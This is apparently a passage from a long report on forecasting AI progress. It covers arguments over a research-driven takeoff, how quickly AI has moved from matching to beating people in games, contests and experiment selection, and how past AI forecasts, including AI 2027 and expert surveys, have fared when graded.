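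Naam also argued in September that there were no signs of runaway acceleration, that keeping the current pace takes exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. METR has since found acceleration at Anthropic, but not runaway acceleration. This finding doesn't affect Naam's argument about resources, because a company can use AI to offset the difficulty of harder problems and see little change in its pace.

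Economists have suggested several things that could stop the loop. Experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, so faster researchers may soon be waiting for chips. Some algorithms help only in very large training runs, so finding better ones would be useless without more training compute. AI may also speed up only the easily checked parts of the work, in which case progress would spurt and then stall. For example, if the programs that run on a company's chips are 50% efficient, even perfect optimisation can only double their speed.

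The time each cycle of the loop takes also limits growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows mathematically that growth can't become infinite by a fixed date unless that time rapidly approaches zero. If training a new model always takes weeks, progress could still be faster than exponential, but it could not become infinite.

### Replies to the sceptics

The 9% figure is an average since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising. If Cotra is right about a tenfold labour uplift, research effort has risen about 3.2 times with equal weights. The average gain over 16 ECI points is then 7% per point, well below the threshold. If nearly all of the rise came with the last 8 points, the gain over those points is more than 15% per point. The method based on uplift per ECI point in Lifland and colleagues' table extrapolates this rise, so the two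 sides partly disagree about whether to use the average or the trend.

The evidence for bottlenecks is also thin. In METR (2026), a note about the economics paper, two of that paper's co-authors write that they don't find the evidence for any bottleneck overwhelming and can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. Attempts to measure how well labour can replace experimental compute have been inconclusive. Researchers may also have found so many algorithms that need large training runs because companies kept building larger clusters. They might find other kinds if computing power stopped growing. METR also found no clear bottleneck at Anthropic, a finding Mowshowitz stresses, but the reasons for it are redacted.

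Companies can also increase their inputs. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips. This economic loop is slower than one that runs through software alone, but it could keep progress accelerating after the software loop weakens. Political opposition to data centres could interrupt the economic loop.

Even if the sceptics are right about the threshold, AI could still advance quickly. Kwa's model rules out explosive growth by design and still produces transformative AI in the 2030s, and Naam himself expects incredibly rapid progress by the standards of nearly any other technology.

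### What to watch for in 2027

The most useful thing to observe would be whether the pace keeps rising. Epoch AI found that two successive straight trends with different slopes fitted three measures of AI progress better than a continuously steepening curve. If Anthropic's models were still improving at about twice the old rate at the end of 2027, despite being much better at research, that would favour Naam. A pace of three or four times the old rate, especially at several companies, would favour Cotra and the AI Futures Project.

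Observers would also need to know what the company spent on computing power. If its progress accelerated while its experimental compute grew no faster than before, that would be strong evidence for a software loop. If progress accelerated only when the company added chips, that would support Tadepalli's view. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the company's research AI performs and how it allocates computing power. This would help if other companies did the same. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much companies spend running AI for their own research.

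An experiment could test the 15% threshold more directly. Researchers would work on whole projects with one of two models ten ECI points apart, assigned at random. At the threshold, the better model should make their research effort about four times as productive as the weaker one does. A survey could help settle the weight on labour. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

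How long progress continues also depends on the kind of improvement. Faster chip programs and cheaper ways to run models would be consistent with a spurt that soon levels off. If AI systems began to find new architectures, or ways for models to learn from much less data, progress would have more room to continue.

The filtered model's date of February 2027 is a median, so if that month passes without an SAR, that would be only mild evidence against the model. If 2028 begins with no SAR and the pace still near double, four of the five methods in the table will have given dates that were too early.

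## How quickly AI has moved from matching people to beating them

Forecasting models depend on guesses about how research works. Another way to estimate how fast AI will pass engineers is to look at how long similar changes took in the past. Forecasters call a set of comparable cases a reference class, and the base rate is how often something has happened in that set.

Any forecast of when AI will be clearly better than working engineers depends largely on the comparison chosen. Suppose an AI has just matched expert programmers in a contest. Someone who compares this to the board game Go will expect AI to pull ahead of working engineers within months, while someone who compares it to self-driving cars will expect that to take a decade or two. Both comparisons are defensible, because some engineering work has a clear score and some doesn't.

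### Chess and Go

Chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner level to better than any human, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) by AI Impacts, a research group that uses the history of technology to help forecast AI. Programs reached a beginner's rating of about 800 in 1957, though that figure comes from a chart whose sources AI Impacts could not find. In 2006 the program Rybka reached a rating of 2902, when the top human, Garry Kasparov, was rated 2851.

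Chess ratings predict results. A player rated d points above an opponent should score, on average:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Rybka's 51-point rating lead therefore gave it an expected score of about 57%. By 2020 the best program was rated 3558, which would give it an expected score of about 98% against the highest-rated human in history. These percentages are rough because programs and people have separate rating lists. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match in 1997, nine years before Rybka's rating, but winning one match did not make it the stronger player overall.

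Beginners are a poor comparison for engineers. If ratings rose steadily, programs took about 33 of the 49 years to go from an average player's rating of 1500 to the level of the best human players. About three years later, their ratings were far enough ahead that they should score three of every four points against those players.

Go programs were just as slow to reach the top human level but improved much faster afterwards. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, says programs reached beginner level before 1987 and matched the best human in 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. Five months later, DeepMind revealed a version trained only by playing against itself, which won 89 of 100 games against the one that had beaten Ke.

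### Contests for programmers and mathematicians

AI has passed the best competitive programmers much faster than it passed the best chess players. At the 2025 world finals of the ICPC, the main programming contest for university teams, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems within the five-hour limit (The Decoder, *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*, 2025). The best human team solved 11.

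AI systems have improved quickly at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that OpenAI's system placed at the 49th percentile of contestants in 2024 and the 98th in 2025. In 2026 a system from the chipmaker Nvidia scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best contestant scored 498.27. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes how Nvidia built the system for the contest. On the previous year's problems, a smaller model scored 130 points at first, 291 after training on past problems, and 468 when it could also generate many solutions, test them and refine them. About half the improvement therefore came from repeated attempts with feedback, which an engineer's work often doesn't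 allow.

Japan's AtCoder World Tour Finals have two divisions. In the heuristic division, contestants spend hours improving a solution to an open-ended optimisation problem, and in the algorithm division they look for exact answers. Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, won the 2025 heuristic final about 9.5% ahead of OpenAI's model, according to GovTech's *Can Humans Prevail Against AI in Coding Competitions*. Before the next final, an agent from Sakana AI won one of AtCoder's regular optimisation contests, beating 804 people with $1,300 worth of computing.

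In July 2026 OpenAI won both divisions easily. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that Psyho guessed people would have needed at least a few more days to match its heuristic score, even though the organisers had picked a problem meant to favour humans. In the algorithm division, OpenAI's system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best of the 12 human finalists scored 4,300. A year earlier, OpenAI's models had not been good enough to enter that division. OpenAI sponsored the event. Its system used extra software to apply more computing power to each problem, so a full claim of superhuman performance would have to include the cost of that computing power.

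AI has improved about as fast in mathematics, but the tests there are worse at showing whether it is ahead of people. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that in July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores for their AI on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Some students also get perfect scores, and no higher score is possible, so the Olympiad can show that AI has matched the best students but not that it has beaten them.

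On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of research-level problems, the best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026. That is a large gain for 14 months, but without a score for mathematicians on the same problems, we can't tell when AI overtook them.

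A few contests are closer to engineering. In Japan's ISUCON, teams have eight hours to make a slow web service faster. In 2026 Claude Code came first after running for all eight hours without human help. Its operator, a former chief technology officer, had spent over three months building and testing the software that directed it (laiso, 2026, *ISUCON2026をClaude Codeが優勝したらしい*). The organisers allowed any use of AI. They put more into the problem than in past years because they expected contestants to use agents (whywaita, 2026, *ISUCON2026 問題解説と講評*). Claude Code therefore beat people who were using AI themselves, a harder test than beating people without it. But the contest scores every change automatically, and laiso is unsure whether the approach would work for building products.

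The 2026 SAT Competition included a similar comparison. SAT solvers are programs that search for solutions to logic problems, which chip designers use to check circuits. In a new track, solvers tuned by AI could win only if they beat the best solver made without it. A team led by Huawei did so, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *LLM For Algorithm Design，华为联合团队斩获SAT 2026大赛AI赛道冠军* (2026). The team had also built its own experts' knowledge into the system, so the result reflects both human and AI work.

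### Choosing experiments

Winning contests doesn't show that an AI can do research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the experimental side of research taste, which the AI Futures Model predicts AI will automate after coding. On eight AI research tasks, the model being tested decided what to try, and a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carried out the experiments. Each run had 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent but could not use AI to choose experiments or interpret the results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became its baseline.

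The main measure is:

compute multiplier = computing time the best expert needed to reach a score / time the model needed to reach the same score

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, so it would need about 17 hours to reach a result that took the best expert 40. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but stays above 1, which would be a tie. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert. The baseline is only the best of a few good researchers on each task, so the best specialist in the world might do better.

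Since December 2025 the multiplier of the leading models has doubled every 3.0 months, compared with every 14 months before that. At the recent rate, leading models go from a tenth of the experts' efficiency to matching them in ten months, and reach 2.3 times their efficiency less than four months later. But the final scores, which don't account for how quickly a model reached them, have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. The same runs can therefore support a claim of explosive progress or of steady progress, depending on which measure a writer picks.

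Each task also came with a quick and accurate score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts never tried this harder version, so the lower figure doesn't show that they would have won. On the tasks with a score, the strongest experts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely did this.

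Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model label 540 of the AI submissions by originality. None contained an invented component, but neither did any of the human submissions.

Even experts often disagree when there is no score to go by. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of research proposals, using experienced safety researchers' preferences as the correct answers. It estimates that human researchers agree with those answers about 77% of the time, so a model could disagree with nearly a quarter of them and still do as well as a person.

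### The crossing times so far

AI Impacts has dated other older cases. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (AI Impacts, 2020) covers a fast strategy game, and AI Impacts (2020) gives a figure for sorting photographs by what they show. The last row of the table uses TasteVal's recent trend.

| Task | Time to reach the best people | Time from there to a clear lead |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 49 years from beginner, about 33 from average player | About 3 years |
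| Go | Over 30 years from beginner | 5 months |
| StarCraft | About 21 years from beginner to high professional level | No date |
| Classifying photographs | 3 years from untrained to trained person | No date |
| Informatics Olympiad | 2 years from the middle of the field | 7% ahead in 2026 |
| AtCoder, optimisation | No date | 1 year from second place |
| AtCoder, algorithms | Within a year of being too weak to enter | Same contest |
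| Choosing experiments (TasteVal) | 10 months from a tenth of experts' efficiency | Under 4 months |

In five of these cases, we can say whether AI had a clear lead within two years of drawing level. It did in Go, both AtCoder divisions and TasteVal, but not in chess. Five cases is a very small sample, so a sensible estimate should be less extreme than the observed 80%. Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives 5/7, or 71%. The three recent successes also come from similar models in the same year. If we count them as one, AI took a clear lead in two out of three cases, and the same rule gives 3/5, or 60%.

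Even 60% may be too high. Researchers can date when AI overtakes people only after it happens, so tasks on which AI has matched people and then stopped improving are easy to miss. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent attempt to collect such dates, found that for some tasks people had tested programs only against experts, which leaves progress below expert level unknown. Companies also enter the contests they expect to do well in. Where there is no agreed score, as in the dispute over Google's chip layouts, there may be no date to record.

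### Self-driving cars

Driving is a better comparison for the parts of engineering that nobody can score quickly. In 2005, robot cars finished a long desert race, the DARPA Grand Challenge. Google started its self-driving project in 2009, and by 2013 Travis Kalanick, then head of Uber, had ridden in a prototype and seen a threat to his company, according to a podcast summary by StationLM. The project became Waymo in 2016. By late 2020, when its technology chief, Dmitri Dolgov, appeared on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Waymo was carrying members of the public with nobody in the driver's seat, 15 years after the desert race.

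The safety record took even longer to build. A summary of Odd Lots' April 2026 podcast episode *Search Engine Presents* credits Waymo with about 200 million driverless miles. It puts Waymo's cars at roughly 80% safer than human drivers on crashes that set off an airbag, and 90% safer on crashes with serious injuries. These figures apply to the places where Waymo has chosen to operate.

Much of the delay comes from how rare the worst failures are. In the United States, somebody dies in a crash roughly once every 80 million miles. Over 200 million miles, human drivers would cause two or three deaths, too few for a reliable comparison. A self-driving car could be safer than a person for years before anyone could prove it.

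Sceptics use self-driving cars as a warning about AI in general. *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance* argues that deployment is at roughly the level of five or even ten years ago, and quotes Karpathy calling it "pretty minimal". Karpathy has a point, since Americans drive 200 million miles about every half hour. But the comparison with ten years ago is wrong, because nobody could hail a car without a safety driver then.

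In 2010 the journalists Timothy B. Lee and Ryan Avent made a bet about autonomous vehicles. It came due in March 2026, and Lee announced that he had won. He didn't restate the terms in his announcement, so the result alone doesn't show which of them had judged the technology better. But a bet requires people to agree in advance on what will count and by when, and people who declare that AI has passed engineers almost never do that.

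### How often technologies jump

A third approach is to study how often technologies in general have suddenly leapt ahead. AI Impacts (2019) measures a jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the old rate, and counts it as large if the answer is at least a hundred. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, examined 37 trends, such as the height of buildings and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. She found ten events that clearly caused large jumps, and five more that caused clear jumps of between ten and a hundred years.

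Nuclear weapons are the obvious example. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. In 1945, nuclear weapons raised that to about 4,500 times as powerful.

About 32% of the trends had at least one large jump, but many trends cover centuries. On average, a trend had 0.001 large jumps a year, or about a 1% chance of one in any decade. The rate for technologies in general is probably lower, because AI Impacts looked for trends in which people suspected a jump. Progress in computer chess was so smooth that a program four years ahead of the trend stands out on the chart.

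This makes it unlikely, before considering other evidence, that AI leapt decades ahead last month. It counts less against claims of takeoff, which are about a faster rate of progress rather than one leap. The growth rate changed sharply at some point in about 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a real jump in AI would be a reason to expect more fast progress afterwards.

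Grace's account of the *Great Eastern*, an 1858 steamship, shows the risk of extrapolating from a growth curve. The ship weighed about five times as much as any before it, which put it roughly 400 years ahead of a straight-line or exponential trend. But the size of British warships had been growing faster than exponentially, on a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. Then the growth stopped, and apparently nobody built a larger ship for forty years.

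Some jumps come from gradual progress that nobody was measuring. Planes got faster for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because they could not fly far enough. In 1919 one crossed without stopping, about four times as fast as the best ocean liners. Similarly, if companies let coding agents work unsupervised only when they are reliable enough, use could rise very suddenly after years of steady improvement in reliability.

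### What this implies for software engineering

Translating a thoroughly tested program or speeding up code is like a contest. Once an AI matches the best specialists at such work, history suggests it will probably be clearly better within two years. *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a recent example in which agents had up to 12 hours to improve working scientific programs. Opus 5.5 beat the experts' versions on 86 of 100.

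Running the payments company's billing system for a year is more like driving. The worst failures are rare, so a good first month is little evidence that they won't happen. Lee notes that goals can also change during a project. The history of self-driving suggests that, for this part of the job, many years will pass between a convincing demonstration and a record that would satisfy a careful customer.

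AI will probably advance faster in software than it did in driving. A company can install a new model in an afternoon, needs no fleet of vehicles, and can undo many mistakes by restoring the old version. But even if the open-ended work takes AI only five years, compared with fifteen for driving, AI could beat engineers at well-tested coding several years before it could replace them.

### Whether AI research has any precedent

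People who expect a takeoff often object that none of these cases apply. Humans did the research in every case, including chess programs and cars, so progress could go only as fast as they could work. If AI does the research, that limit may disappear, and the past will be a poor guide to the speed of progress.

The objection has some force, but there are partial precedents. AlphaGo's successor produced its own training games and improved very quickly. Engineers have also used computers to design better computers for decades, and the result was steady exponential growth rather than a takeoff. More importantly, a lack of precedent is a reason to be less certain in both directions, because AI research could also stall for reasons that no earlier technology ran into.

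Anyone estimating the chance of a takeoff still needs a number to start from, and evidence can then move it. The rule for doing so is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If someone starts with a 1% chance that a takeoff has begun, then sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10, their estimate rises to about 9%. Someone who started at 20% would end up at 71%. A base rate therefore determines how much evidence a person needs before believing something new, but it can't rule it out.

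Jaffe and Sherburn replaced the AI Futures Model's assumption about research judgment with TasteVal's trend. This raised the model's probability that improving judgment alone could sustain a takeoff from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that judgment improves as fast in a real AI company as it does on eight small tasks with a clear score.

The most persuasive evidence for the open-ended part of engineering would resemble Waymo's. Companies would let agents run many real systems for a year or more, then compare the number of serious failures with the number in similar systems run by people.

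## How accurate past forecasts and forecasters have been

People who think a takeoff is close, or decades away, are usually relying on someone's forecast. How much to trust a forecast depends partly on how earlier ones turned out. Researchers have been predicting human-level AI for about seventy years, with large errors in both directions.

### What makes a forecast gradable

Readers can grade a forecast only if it has a date, a threshold and a judge. "AI will soon replace the payments company's engineers" has none of these. "On 31 December 2027 the company's payroll will list fewer than five software engineers" has all three, because the payroll settles the question. If the forecaster also gives a probability, readers can grade it with the Brier score:

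Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave 4% to an event that happened scores (0.04 − 1)², or 0.92, while someone who said 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating. A person who believes 70% should average 0.21 by saying 70%, but 0.30 by saying 100%.

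The threshold a forecasting question sets can matter more than the forecaster's skill. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each of seven Millennium Prize Problems. In late summer 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked experts when AI would solve one of these problems or substantially assist in solving one. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), they put the chance at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

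On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians had verified the 17 million lines of proof with several checking programs by the next day. OpenAI had released a solution to another of the seven, the Navier-Stokes problem, in September.

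If these results count, the 10% forecast gets a very poor score of 0.81. But some panelists had given low numbers because Clay must wait at least two years after publication before it awards a prize. If a solution counts only once Clay has awarded the prize, nothing can count by 2027, and the same forecast gets an excellent score of 0.01. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. The Riemann proof doesn't yet meet those terms. The median forecast from 17 forecasters was December 2035.

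### Forecasts that came too early

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. A few years earlier, he and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would win the world chess championship within ten years. It took about forty years for a computer to beat the champion in a match.

Simon was one of many people to predict when human-level AI would arrive. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed 95 such predictions. More than a third gave a date 16 to 25 years away. Experts' dates were similar to everyone else's, and the predictions that had already failed were similar to those still open. This suggests that most of the predictors knew very little about the date. The analysis is weaker evidence against today's forecasts of one or two years, which don't fit the old pattern and which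 readers can check soon.

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he thought that in three to six months we would be in a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months we "may" be in one where AI writes "essentially all of the code". The first forecast has a date and a number, but Amodei didn't say whose code he meant or who would judge the result. The "may" makes the second forecast nearly impossible to grade.

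After six months, The Information asked Claude to assess the forecast, and Claude gave Anthropic's chief executive an F. It estimated that AI was generating about 40% of all code, but only 20 to 25% of the code that reached production. An industry-wide estimate like this is rough, but the share was clearly far below 90%.

Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* used the more charitable interpretation that Amodei meant Anthropic's own code. Seven months after the forecast, it estimated that AI was writing about 50% of the code Anthropic merged, and close to 90% on some teams. Including single-use scripts would bring the overall figure closer to 90%. Amodei had told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that he meant many teams and "not uniformly". Redwood objects more to this statement than to the original forecast,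 because newspapers repeated "absolutely true" without the qualification.

Redwood reads Amodei's range as implying about a 65% chance within six months. On that reading, the forecast scores 0.42, which is worse than a coin toss but a much smaller error than Simon's. Redwood expected the forecast to come true after 9 to 15 months instead.

That was roughly right, though Anthropic's own figures are hard to reconcile. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, put AI's share of the company's code at "pretty much 100%". Anthropic's June essay put it at more than 80% for May, though its count missed some code Claude had written. A year after the forecast, the technology blog Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) revisited it expecting to mock it, but concluded that AI might well be writing over 90% of all new code. It objected that Amodei had made it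 sound as if AI would simply take over the lines people used to write, when much of the new code was for programs nobody would otherwise have written.

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* quotes Amodei saying that a company where AI writes 90% of the code would need "just as many software engineers", or even more. People who cite his 90% forecast as evidence that AI is replacing engineers are drawing a conclusion he rejected.

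In February 2026 Cherny said on a podcast that by the end of the year everyone would be a product manager and everyone would code, and that the title of software engineer was "going to start to go away". Munis (2026) reported this in *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’*, under a headline saying that software engineers could go extinct that year. The headline's prediction has not come true. In December 2026 companies still employ people with that title, and GitHub advertised its Rust port as the work of "just one engineer", although Cherny had expected the word "builder" to replace "software engineer".

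Cherny's own words are much harder to prove wrong. A title could start to go away if a few start-ups stopped using it, and he didn't name a number or data source to test his forecast against. He also said that he still checked Claude's code and that it was too early to be "totally hands-off". A count of job advertisements by title in February and December would have made his forecast testable.

### Forecasts that came too late

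In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people. Some were experts in fields such as AI and climate, and the others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to AI outcomes that later occurred. The last column below gives the Brier score for the superforecasters' probability.

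| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Superforecasters' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Score reached on MATH (contest problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 0.82 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 0.86 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 0.64 |

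Both groups would have done far better on these four questions by answering 50% each time. They expected too much of green technology, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. The experts' median forecast of how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air was 60 times the amount captured in 2024.

Respondents to the Institute's later surveys made the same error on a smaller scale. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Institute asked LEAP's panel how long METR's 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon at 3.1 hours.

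The experts' median date for an eight-hour horizon at 80% success was 2030. If horizons had kept doubling every 3.6 months from METR's May figure, they would have passed eight hours in October 2026, so the experts must have expected growth to slow sharply. They may have had reasons to expect this, but the trend showed no slowdown.

Some sceptics on the panel expected current methods to reach their limits. On the Millennium question, several argued that language models recombine known techniques and that solving a Millennium problem would need entirely new architectures. One expert cited the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. OpenAI's Navier-Stokes solution came 15 months later. More optimistic panelists had cited a January 2025 statement by Google DeepMind's chief executive that his company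 was close to solving one of the problems, within a year or a year and a half. Sceptics tended to ignore this or dismiss it as corporate talk. His forecast was wrong about the company and about two months too early, a much smaller error than the sceptics made.

Many people became more sceptical at the same time in the second half of 2025. According to Wiblin (2026), reasoning models made short forecasts popular early that year, but forecasts then became longer than they had been before those models appeared. In October FutureSearch (2025) cited Karpathy's doubts about coding agents to support its own slower forecast. FutureSearch had helped with the forecast behind *AI 2027*, but expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as its co-authors did. That forecast cannot yet be judged. Anyone who took that autumn's scepticism as evidence of a plateau was wrong, because METR's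 estimate of the longest 50% horizon more than doubled within four months.

### Grading *AI 2027*

Most scenarios about the future of AI are too vague to grade, but *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, contains dozens of numerical predictions with dates. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared these with what had happened by February 2026 and expressed each result as a pace. A pace of 100% means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted, and 50% means that they moved half as fast. They put the overall pace at about 65%, then raised it to about 75% in July based on preliminary new data.

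The scenario's clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%. Models passed 85% some time between the end of 2025 and April 2026, six to ten months later than forecast. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than predicted, reaching about $20 billion a year against a forecast of $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than forecast.

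The grade for time horizons depends heavily on which forecast the grader uses. METR's 80% horizon advanced at 1.04 times the pace of the middle path in the model behind the scenario, and this comparison is the better test of the model. To test what readers had been told, it is better to use the graph that the Project published alongside the scenario. That graph contained an error and showed a faster path, and the horizon advanced at only 0.66 times its pace.

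The overall figure is just as sensitive. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category, which gave 58 to 66%, but averaging the individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They use these figures to stretch the scenario's calendar:

real time = scenario time / pace

At 58% of the scenario's pace, one year of the scenario takes almost 21 months, and at 84% it takes just over 14. At 65%, the scenario's takeoff during 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

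By August, Lifland and colleagues had raised their estimate from 65% to a range of 70 to 90%. They had dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the SWE-bench miss no longer counted. This is defensible because a measure of the current pace shouldn't depend forever on one early result, and SWE-bench Verified had become a poor test. But people who grade their own forecasts should set such rules before they see the results. Some of the rise may come from the change in what they counted.

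They called their forecast of public concern about AI their biggest error. In the scenario, China merges its AI companies' work into one national effort by mid-2026, and they conceded that this had not happened. They also put their quantitative predictions and results in a public spreadsheet, so readers who distrust their averages can calculate their own.

Uplift in AI research scored worst in the February grading, at 17% of the predicted pace. The newsletter Second Thoughts took this to mean that uplift had reached only 17% of the predicted level, and argued that uplift was the most important part of the forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that they had since lowered their estimate of uplift in early 2025. They thought uplift had been rising about as fast as they expected, but from a lower starting point.

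Nine months later, the same quantity had gone from far behind the scenario to ahead of it. After METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. Both figures are estimates, because nobody observes the speedup directly, and part of the change between them comes from better information about the same companies rather than from a change in the speedup itself.

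### How the Project's dates moved

Kokotajlo and Lifland have also published their own forecasts for years, more fully than most people in the field. *AI 2027* was set in 2027 because its authors thought that was the most likely single year. Even then, their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving, were later. According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed* (2026), several newspapers compared the old most likely year with a new median, and so reported a much larger delay than there had been. In the table, AGI means the Project's TED-AI.

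| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | AGI | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | AGI | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, with *AI 2027* | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Spring 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

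Lifland's forecast for coding also moved later and then earlier. In April 2025 his median for the Superhuman Coder was 2030. In January 2026 he gave 2032 for the Automated Coder, even though it is an easier milestone. That spring the AI Futures Project attributed the return to earlier dates mainly to faster growth in the time horizons METR measures. Kokotajlo had also cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

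In August the group felt somewhat more confident than before. Kokotajlo was struck by how three ways of estimating the Automated Coder date gave nearly the same answer. The agreement was weak evidence, because he had supplied the inputs to all three, and the group admitted that its existing views might have subconsciously biased its choice of such inputs. At that point he gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. In November, everyone in the group thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

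The group's most aggressive model had given such an acceleration a probability of less than 4%. If METR's figures are right, that forecast scores more than 0.92, less than three months after the group published it. The result counts against the model more than against the forecasters, who adjust its output before giving their own dates.

Good forecasters should change their forecasts when new evidence arrives, and mocking them for it only encourages others to keep quiet. Repeated changes in the same direction are more worrying, because forecasters who use evidence well shouldn't be able to predict which way their next revision will go. If they could, they should have made it already. Kokotajlo moved his AGI date later four times in a row between February 2025 and January 2026, and then moved his dates earlier three times in a row. The evidence may simply have favored later dates for a while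 and then earlier ones, but slow updating would produce the same pattern.

Mowshowitz thinks it was slow updating, at least in November. He argues that people who changed their minds because of METR's report should have done so months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace all along. This is easier to say in hindsight, and the companies had obvious reasons to exaggerate. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50%.

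### Four hundred forecasters on 2025

The AI 2025 survey is a useful comparison because its 421 participants answered fixed questions and didn't grade themselves. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes most of them as junior people in AI, recruited mainly through a newsletter and posts on X. Half of the participants expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

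| Question | Value when the survey ran | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
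| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

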